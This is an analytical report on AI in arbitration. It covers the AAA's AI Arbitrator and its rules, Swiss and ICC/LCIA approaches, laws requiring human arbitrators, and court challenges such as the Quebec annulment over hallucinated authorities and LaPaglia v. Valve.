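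Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment. Court attorneys there spend about four minutes on each case.

In the trial, unaided students spotted 11 of the 18 requests that did not match the complaint, and students with the AI assistant spotted 17. The effect is large, though the numbers are small. It would probably be smaller in arbitration. Defendants respond in only 6% of those debt cases, so nobody was there to point out the errors, whereas in the pump case each side pays lawyers to find the other's mistakes.

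On some legal tasks, AI tools do better than people. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time and the best tool 73.3%. Deciding a dispute is different, because there is often no agreed right answer. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern.

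A party with the law on its side would prefer the model. But the result also suggests that a human and a model can correct each other, since each responded to something the other largely ignored. They may share other weaknesses. *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?* (2026) argues that much American judicial reasoning breaks the norms of principled reasoning, and judicial opinions are an obvious source of training material for legal AI.

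The best way to use these different strengths is to have AI check the arbitrator's work rather than have the arbitrator check AI's work. After writing the finding on the steel, the arbitrator could ask a tool to list every factual statement in the draft that the record does not support and every argument in the plant's submission that the draft does not answer. The arbitrator can check each item against a page in the file, so a false alarm takes only a few minutes to dismiss. If the tool misses a flaw, the award is no worse than it would have been without AI, provided the arbitrator did not work less carefully because they expected the tool to find it. A tool used this way might catch the footnote about unfiltered seawater that the summary left out.

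The arbitrator should ask an AI tool for a list of problems rather than a corrected draft, because revising with Gemini often made the best Minnesota memos worse.

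## Awards drafted by AI and reviewed by a human arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) runs a service in which an AI system drafts the whole award, including the reasons, and a human arbitrator checks it. The AAA launched this "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide on documents alone. According to Mayer Brown (2025), no other major arbitral institution had yet used AI to generate awards.

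The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm. Mondaq (2026) reports that it was trained on more than 1,500 annotated AAA construction awards. Bridget McCormack, the head of the AAA and a former chief justice of Michigan, said in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges* that about 20 software agents divide the work. Some break down the claims and match them to the evidence, others reason about the dispute, and others write the draft.

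The American Arbitration Association (AAA) product page, *AI Arbitrator*, now offers the service for commercial cases too. The AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, apply to any two-party dispute on the platform. But Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, reports that the AAA considers the tool unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complex facts, which excludes the dispute over the corroded pumps. The same two companies might still use it for a smaller dispute, for example if the pump maker also sold the plant $60,000 of spare seals and the plant withheld $15,000 because they arrived late.

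### From filing to award

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | The claimant opts in, outlines the dispute and pays $2,500 | None set |
| Response | The respondent opts in or declines | 10 business days |
| Submissions | The claimant's case, the respondent's case, then the claimant's reply | 10 business days each |
| Feedback | The parties comment on the AI's summaries | None set |
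| Draft | The AI writes an award with "brief reasoning" | Shares five business days with the review |
| Review | The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the award | Five business days from the feedback deadline |

If the plant declines and the seal contract provides for AAA arbitration, the case follows the AAA's ordinary procedure. If the plant opts in, the case takes about nine weeks plus the feedback stage. A counterclaim adds up to two weeks and another $2,500.

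The feedback stage is the best part of the design. An AI summary that leaves out a party's best point is hard for an arbitrator to detect, but the party's own lawyers will notice the omission at once. If the summary of the plant's case omitted an email in which the pump maker promised a firm delivery date, the plant could say so before anyone decided the case. McCormack, who used to review about 2,000 applications a year as a judge, says lower courts often ignored an issue a party had raised. Few human tribunals show the parties a summary of their case and ask whether it is correct.

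However, the parties see the AI's list of key issues but not its analysis of them, and they never see the draft award. The email could appear in the approved summary but play no part in the analysis, and only the human arbitrator could notice the omission.

Rule R-6 also limits both the AI and the human arbitrator to the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions. This prevents the case from being decided on a legal theory that neither side has addressed, as long as the arbitrator removes any such theory from the AI's draft.

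Parties can also rehearse their cases. In March the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to produce a non-binding decision from one side's documents. Lerner advises parties to organise their submissions for "AI readability" and test them on the simulator. Careful lawyers have always written for the decision-maker, but they have not usually been able to test a brief on the decision-maker's reasoning first. If the pump maker rehearses its case ten times and the plant doesn't, the pump maker has an advantage unrelated to the seals, and the human reviewer may not know about it.

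### What the human arbitrator does

The AI selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster. The arbitrator must be independent and disclose any conflict. If a party objects on one of the listed grounds, such as bias, the AAA replaces the arbitrator with another picked by the AI. Removal is therefore easier than at most institutions, but the parties have no say in the replacement. Mondaq points out that the AAA has not published its selection criteria.

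The AAA's descriptions of the human role do not quite match. Under Rule R-2, the parties consent to have the AI make a "preliminary decision", which the human then reviews, revises as needed, validates and finalises. On its product page, the AAA denies that the tool makes decisions and says the arbitrator intervenes three times, first editing the AI's summary of the key issues, then giving feedback on its analysis of them, and finally revising the draft award. This is a much better process than a single review at the end, because the arbitrator can correct an error before the AI bases an award on it. But Rule R-8 provides only for the last of the three interventions. Rule R-3 allows, but does not require, the arbitrator to direct the AI at other times "as needed".

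The award is due five business days after the feedback deadline, and the AAA extends that date only in exceptional circumstances. The rules do not specify when the AI must appoint the arbitrator. McCormack says the arbitrator is there from the beginning, while Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* places the selection after the feedback stage. An arbitrator appointed early can read the submissions as they arrive and form a view before the AI produces one, while one appointed after the feedback stage starts with the AI's account of the case and has about a week to finish.

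The fee also limits the time an arbitrator can spend on a case. The $2,500 covers both the AAA's administration and the arbitrator's pay, so an arbitrator who charged $400 an hour would be paid for just over six hours even if they received the entire sum. That may be enough for an argument about late seals. McKinsey's *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI* lists a tenfold increase in caseload capacity as a goal of the project, and the AAA's page names 17 arbitrators who work with the tool. Unless the AAA recruits many more, a growing caseload would leave each of them less time per case.

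The AAA trains its reviewers, but by March 2026 it had not published guidance on how closely they must read the submissions and the draft, according to the same Mondaq article. A reviewer who read the award quickly and signed it would comply with Rule R-8, as would one who rewrote half of it.

A losing party would struggle to find out how much the arbitrator had changed the AI's draft. By accepting the rules of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or any AAA employee as a witness. They can request copies of case documents, except those the AAA considers privileged or confidential, which probably include the draft. In the Yukos case, Russia had to hire linguists to estimate how much of the awards the tribunal's assistant had written. The AAA holds both the AI's draft and the signed award, so anyone with access could compare them in seconds.

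### Savings, cases and tests

The AAA claims that the service is 20% to 25% faster and 35% to 45% cheaper than ordinary documents-only arbitration. Its product page attributes savings of this size to "early results" in construction disputes, but the figures must originally have come from tests or projections. An AAA-ICDR leaflet (2025) already claimed cost savings of over 35% in October 2025, the month before the launch. The service had one case when The Verge interviewed McCormack in February 2026, and Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had not issued its first award by March, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) attributes the figures to early testing.

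The AAA does not appear to have published a later count of cases by early December. It also has not disclosed how often its arbitrators changed the AI's draft, which would be the most useful information about human control here. It could publish a total without identifying any case. AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a set of slides for UNCITRAL, lists "human edits" among the ways it monitors accuracy, so the AAA presumably keeps a record of them.

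Even that total would be hard to interpret. If arbitrators approved 95% of drafts unchanged, the drafts might be excellent or the arbitrators might be skimming. A better test would be to plant errors. The AAA could take 100 completed cases, generate a draft award for each, insert one serious mistake in half of them, and count how many of the mistakes its trained reviewers found in the time they normally have. This would be harder than the law students' task in the Los Angeles trial, because a reviewer of a draft award must also notice when an argument is missing.

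The AAA has disclosed more about the AI than about the human reviewer. Before the launch, it tested the system against completed cases and set "human parity" rather than perfection as the benchmark. That is a reasonable standard, since two good arbitrators will sometimes disagree about the same case. But the result depends on which cases the AAA used, because a system can more easily reproduce an award it was trained on. McCormack said that John Choi, a law professor, had compared the tool with a human baseline and that the results were excellent, but as of February the AAA had not released them.

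McCormack's main defence of the service is that companies often drop a $15,000 dispute because deciding it would cost too much, and for them an imperfect review is better than no decision. The argument is persuasive for a dispute over late seals, but it gets weaker as the sums grow and the parties can afford an arbitrator who reads everything first.

The Canadian provider ADR Chambers (2026) went further in August, when it launched aiADR for small disputes. Its AI "reaches a decision", and a human arbitrator then confirms that the reasoning is sound before the award is issued. The company's announcement does not mention any human involvement in the analysis before that review.

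### Whether the parties' consent is enough

The non-delegation rule protects the parties' choice of decision-maker, so the argument for consent is that a process in which AI writes the first draft respects that choice if the parties agreed to it. Popplewell's judgment in P v Q also treated the parties' agreement as relevant to what a tribunal secretary may do.

The argument against letting the parties agree to have AI decide is that an award is more than a private bargain. Courts enforce awards with almost no review of the merits, and in return the state sets minimum conditions that the parties can't waive. On this view, one of those conditions is that an arbitrator decides. The Wolters Kluwer post on the ICC's rules takes this position, excluding "decisional" work from AI even where both sides agree.

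Other critics worry about how well the parties understand what they accept. Omer Er, a New York lawyer quoted in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, expects losing parties to allege improper delegation. Er wants rules, which the parties cannot waive, requiring institutions to disclose how far the AI was involved and what data it used. Er also warns that a system trained on past awards may repeat old biases and suppress new legal arguments. A plant that opts in after a dispute has arisen, with a lawyer and an ordinary arbitration available, has given meaningful consent. But McCormack expects most cases to come once companies write the service into their contracts, and the consent of a small subcontractor that signed a standard form two years before the dispute is much less meaningful.

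The two views differ less than they seem to, because under the AAA's rules the parties consent to a preliminary decision that a human reviews, revises and validates, not to a decision made by software alone. If the arbitrator signs the draft unread, the parties did not get what they agreed to, and their consent is no defence. If the arbitrator studies the submissions and would defend every finding, it is hard to see what has been delegated. Consent can therefore allow an arbitrator to take more help, but it cannot replace the arbitrator's own decision.

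Parties who want an AI's answer can have one without an arbitral award. They can agree by contract to accept the result, as they might accept a surveyor's valuation, or choose the advisory award available under Rule R-13. They would give up enforcement under the New York Convention, which is the benefit that justifies the state's conditions.

### Three degrees under Swiss law

Gabriel and Latzel examine this question for arbitrations seated in Switzerland, assuming the parties have agreed to the use of AI. They distinguish three degrees of AI involvement, based on how much of the thinking the AI does.

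In AI-assisted drafting, the AI may summarise arguments or write the procedural history, but the arbitrator writes the decision. Gabriel and Latzel consider this permissible even without the parties' consent if the tool runs locally and keeps the data confidential. If the arbitrator uses a business service run by another company, they would let either party veto it. They would allow consumer chatbots only with express consent.

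Their conditions protect data, because they consider the AI's influence on the decision negligible at this stage. That seems right for the procedural history but too relaxed for summaries, since a local tool can omit the footnote about unfiltered seawater as easily as a public one.

The second degree is the supervised AI arbitrator, where the AI generates the whole award and a human scrutinises and adopts it. Gabriel and Latzel place the AAA's service in this category. Scholars agree that this is permissible if the human really performs the review, but some insist that the human personally write the substantive part, while others require only that every decision in the award result from the arbitrator's own assessment, whoever wrote the text.

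Gabriel and Latzel compare AI to a tribunal secretary. Most Swiss commentators would let a secretary draft an entire award if the tribunal gives clear instructions beforehand and supervises closely, so Gabriel and Latzel require the same of an arbitrator who uses AI. They consider a prompt that tells the AI how to write the procedural part enough instruction for that part, but for the substance the arbitrator must also direct the AI on the key issues, including which facts and law to rely on.

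The AAA's service meets the first half of this test only if the arbitrator uses the early stages well. An arbitrator who edits the list of issues and corrects the analysis is directing the AI's drafting, but mostly by responding to an analysis the AI proposed. An arbitrator who waits for the finished draft has given no instructions, and a Swiss court that adopted the test would probably find that insufficient. ADR Chambers describes a service in which the human takes part only after the AI has decided, which would also be hard to reconcile with the test.

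In the third degree, an autonomous AI arbitrator writes and issues the award with no human involved. Gabriel and Latzel question whether Swiss law would accept this and propose a hybrid in which a human arbitrator hears appeals. The hybrid has an advantage over the AAA's design because an appealing party has read the AI's award, has a strong incentive to find its errors, and can point them out to the human arbitrator.

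If a human arbitrator reviews an AI-drafted award only on appeal, an award that nobody appeals could become binding without any person having considered the case. The losing party would have to pay for human review, and might not think it worthwhile in a dispute over $15,000.

The AAA could get much of the same advantage within its present rules by sending the draft to both parties and giving them five business days to comment before the arbitrator signs it. Some parties would use the time to reargue the case, but the parties are also the most likely to know where the draft is weakest, and the arbitrator would learn this from their comments.

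### Laws that require a human arbitrator

Several countries exclude the third degree by statute, at least for some cases:

- **Netherlands:** Article 1023 of the Code of Civil Procedure opens the role of arbitrator to any natural person with legal capacity.
- **Spain:** Article 13 of the Arbitration Act refers to natural persons in full possession of their civil rights.
- **Portugal:** Article 9 of the 2011 arbitration law requires arbitrators to be natural persons with full capacity.
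- **France:** Article 1450 of the Code of Civil Procedure reserves the role for natural persons, but it belongs to the rules on domestic arbitration. Article 1506, which extends some of those rules to international cases, does not include it.

Legislators wrote these provisions mainly to keep companies and other organisations from acting as arbitrators, but the wording excludes software just as clearly. Other laws only imply that an arbitrator must be human. Under section 26 of the English Arbitration Act, an arbitrator's authority is personal and ends on death. The UNCITRAL Model Law refers to a "person" approached about an appointment, without defining the word. The US Federal Arbitration Act, which governs many of the AAA's cases, does not expressly require a human arbitrator either.

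None of this settles the legal position of the AAA's service. Because a natural person signs each award, the service appears to satisfy even the Dutch statute. A challenger would have to argue that the signatory did not really act as the arbitrator, which is again a question of delegation.

Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes California's bill SB 574 as a step towards the first state ban on arbitrators delegating decisions to generative AI. If the bill became law, the phrase "preliminary decision" in the AAA's rules would be an obvious target for challenge, and the AAA would do well to replace it with "draft".

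### The same award under the ICC and LCIA texts

Suppose the seal contract had named the ICC or the LCIA, and the sole arbitrator, with both sides' written consent, had used a private AI tool to draft the award and then reviewed the draft.

| Degree | ICC texts | LCIA texts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted drafting | Fits the list of tasks for secretaries if the arbitrator reviews the file and the text | Fits if the parties approve the tasks |
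| Supervised AI arbitrator | Reasoning is not on the list, and the parties' consent does not add it | Possible by analogy with a secretary's first draft, if the parties approve it |
| Autonomous AI arbitrator | Conflicts with the ban on delegating the decision | Conflicts with the ban on delegating the decision |

The LCIA is the more permissive of the two because its parties may let a secretary, and so arguably an AI, write a first draft. But Article 14.8 would not let them authorize a "preliminary decision".

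The arbitrator's position would be weaker at the ICC. The list of tasks is only guidance, so the award might still stand, but an arbitrator who planned to work this way should ask the Secretariat first. Unlike the AAA, neither institution would let software choose the arbitrator.

The AAA's AI Led Arbitration Rules provide for judgment in any US federal or state court but do not mention a seat. Parties to an international case on the AAA's platform, such as a Norwegian seller and a Chilean buyer, should therefore name one in their agreement, since the seat's law determines whether a human must decide the case and how closely a court will examine the arbitrator's review.

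ICC and LCIA tribunals could adopt the AAA's feedback stage without adopting the rest of its process. A tribunal that uses AI to summarise a submission can send the summary to the party that wrote it and allow a week for corrections. The plant's lawyers, for example, would quickly find the missing footnote. Sharing the summary would not disclose the tribunal's deliberations.

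## What courts do when an arbitrator relied on AI

On 22 April 2026, a court in Montreal annulled an award over an arbitrator's use of AI. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first such decision by any state court, and no second one appears to have followed by early December. An American challenge on the same point had failed four months earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. The case law therefore consists of one domestic judgment at first instance. Lawyers have to work out the rest from the general grounds for challenging awards, which legislators wrote without software in mind.

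### A late claim and five false authorities

The dispute in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (Quebec Superior Court, 2026) was about money and a missed deadline. Centre de Santé Osman runs a residence that houses adults for Québec's public health system. It claimed about C$1.2 million for August 2019 to July 2022, before its first resident arrived. The local health authority refused in August 2021 and confirmed its refusal that November. Under a national agreement with ARIHQ, the association that represents such residences, Osman or ARIHQ had 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement. ARIHQ gave notice in August 2024, nearly three years after the refusal.

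The parties chose a sole arbitrator from a list of ten names in the agreement. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, the arbitrator issued an award dated 8 August that dismissed the claim as late. ARIHQ and Osman asked the court to annul the award.

Their first argument was that the arbitrator had got the law wrong. Québec's Civil Code sets a three-year limitation period for this kind of claim and, as a matter of public policy, forbids parties to agree on a different one. Justice Sheehan rejected the argument. A court hearing an annulment request may not review the merits, so it cannot annul an award because the arbitrator misread a statute, even a mandatory one, unless the result itself offends fundamental principles. The 90 days were also a notice requirement rather than a limitation period, and in 2012 the Court of Appeal had upheld a 120-day notice clause in a construction contract.

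The second argument was that the arbitrator had relied on sources that did not exist.

| What the award cited | What the court found |
|---|---|
| A 2016 article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand | Nobody could find it |
| Two Court of Appeal decisions, from 2002 and 2005 | The reference numbers lead to other decisions on unrelated subjects |
| A Superior Court decision from 2011 | The same |
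| An arbitral award accepting a 30-day contractual deadline | Québec's legal publisher SOQUIJ confirmed that it does not exist; a decision with a similar number concerns a deadline set by statute |

These were the only authorities that supported the arbitrator's own reasoning. The award cited other case law only when summarising the parties' positions.

Article 646 of Québec's Code of Civil Procedure lists the only grounds for annulment, and the health authority pointed out that the use of AI is not one of them. The judge agreed but relied on a listed ground, failure to respect the arbitral procedure. Parties who choose an arbitrator may expect that person to decide, and the Court of Appeal had already held that the procedure includes the deliberations. The deliberations are secret so that the award reflects only the arbitrators' opinions. The judge also treated writing the reasons as part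 of deciding, and concluded that the chosen arbitrator must write the decision and not delegate it to third parties.

The next paragraph of the judgment softens what sounds like a ban on all AI drafting. It allows researchers, clerks, and help with translation and citations, provided that the arbitrator keeps responsibility for the drafting. An arbitrator who instructs a tool closely and then checks and rewrites its draft could rely on that paragraph, but a losing party could rely on the one before it.

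A court does not automatically annul an award because of a breach of procedure. It must weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process, and how much it affected the award. The judge thought this breach was serious enough to shake confidence in arbitration generally. Because the false authorities were central, a party could reasonably believe that checking them would have led the arbitrator to reconsider. The court annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

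If the arbitrator had cited five real decisions and misunderstood all of them, that error of law would not have been enough to set aside the award.

Some of the judge's general remarks on AI are less reliable than the ruling. For example, the judge said that information given to an AI tool enters its database and may reach other users, which is not true of every tool. The result does not depend on this claim.

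### Whether the court found that AI wrote the reasons

Commentators describe the finding differently. According to Noerr, the court found that the arbitrator had relied on AI instead of independent judgement for the decision as a whole. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer similarly says that AI drafted all of the award's reasoning. Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (2026) more cautiously calls the authorities "likely generated by AI". Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* stresses that the use of AI was not itself the ground for annulment.

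In paragraph 114 of the judgment, the judge concludes on the balance of probabilities that the arbitrator's authority had been delegated and that the arbitrator had given up the role of reviewing the result. The reason, given in paragraph 115, is that every legal authority the arbitrator relied on was non-existent and "hallucinated". The judge made no finding about which tool the arbitrator used, what the prompts were, or who wrote any particular sentence. The commentators' claim that AI wrote all the reasoning is their own further inference.

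The arbitrator has given a different account. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) quotes the arbitrator's comments to the trade publication Global Arbitration Review. According to those comments, the arbitrator wrote the award personally, then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities and did not check them. The judgment does not mention this explanation. If the explanation is true, the delegation was much smaller than most summaries of the case suggest.

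The arbitrator's version does not fit the award perfectly, however. Three consecutive paragraphs mostly report what the invented decisions held, so the tool apparently supplied legal propositions as well as footnotes. The court might have annulled the award even on the arbitrator's version, since it faulted the failure to review. But the judge also considered help with citations acceptable, and the arbitrator's lawyers could have argued that the tool had only given that kind of help, badly.

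The health authority relied on Federal Court cases in which immigration officers had used Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool, to process applications. The judge distinguished them because the evidence there showed that the officer, not the software, had made each decision. Chinook also contains no AI. Still, the comparison suggests that evidence of a personal decision, such as a draft dated before the tool's additions, would have helped the arbitrator most.

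There appears to be no appeal ruling as of early December 2026. The judgment comes from a single judge, applies Québec's code to a dispute within the province, and does not bind courts abroad. Gleiss Lutz's *When the Arbitrator Uses ChatGPT & Co* nevertheless suggests it could send a signal as far as Germany. That is plausible because Québec's list of grounds closely resembles the lists that courts apply to international awards.

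### LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia bought computer games on Steam, Valve's online store, and claimed that Valve's breaches of competition law had cost him $3,266.72. An AAA arbitrator heard his claim together with those of 22 other customers over ten days in December 2024, and rejected them all in January 2025. Morrow (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, asked a federal court in California to annul the award on LaPaglia's behalf. One of the three grounds was that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI.

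The evidence for that ground was circumstantial:

- The award included statements that were not in the record and had no source, about the gaming platform Roblox, a partnership between Sony and Microsoft, and competition in China.
- During a break in the hearing, the arbitrator mentioned having used ChatGPT to write a short article for an aviation club.
- The arbitrator wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos, and the 29-page award came 15 days after the last brief, with Christmas and New Year in between.
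- A law clerk asked ChatGPT about the Roblox paragraph, and it replied that the awkward phrasing suggested AI.

Each item has an innocent explanation. Many people who would use a chatbot for a club article would not use it for an award. An arbitrator who has sat through ten days of evidence can write 29 pages in two weeks, especially with a flight to catch. The petition dismissed the award's mention of horror elements on Roblox as false because Roblox is a children's game, but the platform hosts user-made games, including horror games, and the arbitrator may have known this. Deciding a case on facts that neither side raised is a fault, but it is the same fault whether the facts came from a chatbot or a newspaper.

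ChatGPT's opinion is the petition's weakest evidence, since a chatbot cannot reliably recognise AI-generated text. Valve's reply, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), called it the only purported evidence, but the petition offered other evidence. Valve also pointed out that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that does not contain it. The blog traced the words to an annotation printed with the case report.

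In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation*, the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition on 9 December 2025 because it had no jurisdiction, so it did not rule on the arbitrator's alleged use of AI. The Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts the power to hear a request to annul an award. A party must show either that the request raises a question of federal law or that the parties are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake.

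LaPaglia's original claims rested on federal competition law, but under a 2022 Supreme Court decision the judge could consider only the request to annul the award, which depended on the arbitration agreement. The arbitrator had awarded LaPaglia nothing, the damages could not have exceeded $9,800.16 even if tripled, and the petition gave no figure for legal fees. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June 2025. The order does not record whether anyone raised the AI issue in that court.

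This obstacle matters mostly for small domestic claims. The American statute that implements the New York Convention gives federal courts jurisdiction over international awards regardless of the amount in dispute, so a case between a Norwegian pump maker and a Chilean plant would not fail for the same reason.

### The grounds that fit delegation

None of the main texts mentions AI or delegation, so a challenger must fit the complaint into a more general ground.

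| Text | Best fit for delegation | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| New York Convention, Article V(1)(d) | The tribunal's composition or procedure departed from the parties' agreement or, without one, from the law of the seat | The court "may" refuse enforcement but need not |
| New York Convention, Article V(2)(b) | Enforcement would be contrary to the enforcing country's public policy | Courts read public policy narrowly |
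| UNCITRAL Model Law, Article 34 | Much the same two grounds, as reasons for annulment at the seat | Three months to apply |
| English Arbitration Act 1996, section 68 | Unfair conduct, or failure to follow the agreed procedure | Substantial injustice |
| US Federal Arbitration Act, section 10 | The arbitrators exceeded their powers, or were guilty of misbehaviour | Misbehaviour must have prejudiced a party's rights |

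Article V(1)(d) is the closest ground to the one the Montreal court used. Suppose the presiding arbitrator in the pump case had a chatbot decide whether the steel was below grade, the plant lost, and the pump maker asked a Chilean court to enforce the award. The plant would argue that the parties had agreed to three human decision-makers under the LCIA Rules, but a program had decided the main issue. The pump maker would answer that those rules ban delegation only to a tribunal secretary. The plant has the better argument, because the ban protects the parties' choice of decision-maker and would be pointless if a program could replace the arbitrator.

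The plant's case would be much weaker if the chatbot had only drafted a finding that the arbitrators had already reached. The arbitrators would still have failed to ask for the parties' approval, which the LCIA requires before a secretary drafts anything, but the plant would have to persuade the court that this rule also covers software. An express agreement that no arbitrator may delegate a decision to any technology would establish that the ban on delegating decisions covers software, but not that the approval rule does.

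If the parties agreed to let AI decide, public policy is the losing side's better ground for resisting enforcement. Article V(1)(d) would help little, because a procedure that follows the parties' agreement cannot breach it. Under the public policy ground in Article V(2)(b), a court may refuse enforcement on its own initiative if its country regards a human decision-maker as fundamental. No court seems to have ruled on this yet. In the Montreal case, the public policy argument concerned the 90-day deadline, not the AI.

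Article 34 of the Model Law also lets a court suspend the annulment case, at a party's request, so that the tribunal can repair the defect. This would work if the arbitrator decided the case personally and then added false citations, but not if the arbitrator delegated the decision to AI, since the case would go back to the person who had failed to decide it.

Mayer Brown argue that a tribunal may breach its duty of fairness under English law if it introduces invented authorities without giving the parties a chance to address them. They compare this with P v D (2019), in which the High Court set aside an award that rested on a finding nobody had put to the relevant witness. The comparison holds for any authority that first appears in the award, real or invented, though a real one that only confirms counsel's argument would rarely cause injustice.

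Under section 73 of the same Act, a party loses the right to object if it could have discovered the problem with reasonable diligence and did not raise it. This matters when the other side supplied the false authority. Bell (2025), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, warned that reliance on fabricated references is as much a risk in arbitration as in court. Suppose the pump maker's brief cites an invented judgment, the plant's lawyers fail to look it up, and the tribunal repeats it in the award. The plant may be unable to complain, because a search would have taken a few minutes. A false citation in an award also does not always show that the arbitrators used AI, since they may have copied it from a brief.

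In the United States, LaPaglia argued that the arbitrator had exceeded the powers granted by an agreement that promised "a neutral arbitrator", a written decision and a statement of reasons. The argument is sound if the facts support it. But American courts make excess of powers hard to establish, and a party relying on the misbehaviour ground must also show prejudice.

ICC tribunals often sit in Paris, where the closest ground for setting aside an award over an arbitrator's use of AI is that the tribunal failed to comply with its mandate. Mayer Brown thinks a party could use this ground by showing that AI effectively replaced the arbitrator. The French rule that arbitrators must be natural persons supports such a challenge only indirectly, because it covers domestic cases.

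### Whether the AI must have changed the result

Courts disagree on how much a breach must have affected the outcome. English judges ask whether the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity. In the Yukos case, the Dutch test was whether compliance would have changed the outcome, which is harder to meet. Article V(1)(d) of the Convention does not mention the outcome, but a court can take it into account when deciding whether to refuse enforcement.

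The Montreal judge found that the breach had probably had an important effect, though the evidence was mixed. The claim was almost three years late, and a real Court of Appeal decision upheld a similar notice clause, so an arbitrator who had done the research properly could easily have dismissed the claim too. But the arbitrator had relied on a different theory, that parties can agree to forfeit a right after a deadline, whereas the judge understood forfeiture to require a statute. The court also heard that another arbitrator had reached the opposite result on the same issue. On these facts, an English court could plausibly have decided either way.

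A winner has a strong interest in a test like this. The pump maker did not choose how the presiding arbitrator would work, and it may have spent two years and a great deal of money to get the award. If one footnote on a side issue is false, making both parties start again would punish them for the arbitrator's mistake.

The test works badly, though, when the complaint is that nobody made the decision. Asking what the tribunal would have decided without the chatbot assumes that the tribunal reached a decision of its own. If it did not, the court can answer only by deciding who should have won, which it is not allowed to do. LaPaglia's petition cited a useful American precedent, Move v Citigroup, in which the appeal court annulled an award because an impostor without the necessary qualifications had sat on the panel and there was no way to know whether this had affected the outcome.

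The better rule is for courts to annul an award without proof that AI affected the outcome if AI decided an issue on which the award depends, and to require that proof for any lesser use. This is compatible with the Montreal judgment, in which the judge expressly left room for a different result where the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important point.

### What a losing party can prove

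One reason the Montreal judge gave for barring arbitrators from delegating was that deliberations are secret, but that secrecy also hides any delegation. English courts almost never order arbitrators to produce their documents, and the ICC's reviewers do not routinely ask how a tribunal drafted its award. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without obvious signs such as hallucinations.

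The judgment helps challengers on the standard of proof. The health authority argued that the court needed expert evidence to find that the arbitrator had used AI. The judge applied the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, and needed no expert because anyone could look up the reference numbers and see that they led to other cases.

But this method catches only careless users. The arbitrator said a tool had added some authorities to a finished award, and the award was set aside. An arbitrator who has a chatbot decide the whole case and then checks that every citation is real leaves no such evidence. As AI tools invent fewer authorities, losing parties will have this evidence less often, even if delegation becomes more common.

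Software that claims to recognise AI writing is a poor substitute. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of the paragraphs that people write, it will flag about ten in a 200-paragraph award that an arbitrator wrote personally. A losing party that shows the judge only those ten will seem to have a strong case. The linguists in the Yukos case had an advantage because they were comparing the awards with a particular suspect's earlier writings, whereas a chatbot can write in almost any style, including the arbitrator's.

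Proving that AI wrote the text would not be enough under the Hague court's test in Yukos, because the text alone cannot show whether the arbitrators checked it and adopted it as their own.

In *Arbitration: righting wrongs*, Lim, D'Costa and Campbell describe DJP v DJO (2025), in which Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the annulment of an award because nearly half of it was copied, almost word for word, from earlier awards. The copying came to light only because the same respondent happened to have been a party to the other cases and could compare the awards. A chatbot's draft would be harder to detect this way because there is usually no original to compare it with.

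The plant's lawyers could still look for signs of delegation in an award against the plant, such as facts that neither side put forward, like the Roblox sentence, or answers to arguments that nobody made. Records showing very few hours spent on a long award would add some support. None of this would prove delegation, and in most cases the only direct evidence would be the arbitrator's own records or an admission.

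As an intermediate step, a court could ask the arbitrators which AI tools they used and for which tasks, once a party has identified something specific that is hard to explain. The court would not ask for their prompts or drafts. But if courts draw no conclusion from a refusal to answer, as in Yukos, an arbitrator with something to hide will do best to stay silent.

### The UNCITRAL colloquium

Two months before the Montreal judgment, UNCITRAL held its *Colloquium on the use of artificial intelligence in dispute resolution* (2026) in New York on 16 and 17 February, during a session of the working group of states that deals with arbitration. The three-hour first panel covered arbitrators' use of AI and its effect on the recognition and enforcement of awards. The speakers included Kevin Nash of the LCIA, Ashleigh Brocchieri of the ICC's International Court of Arbitration, and representatives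 of Ciarb and the AAA's international division.

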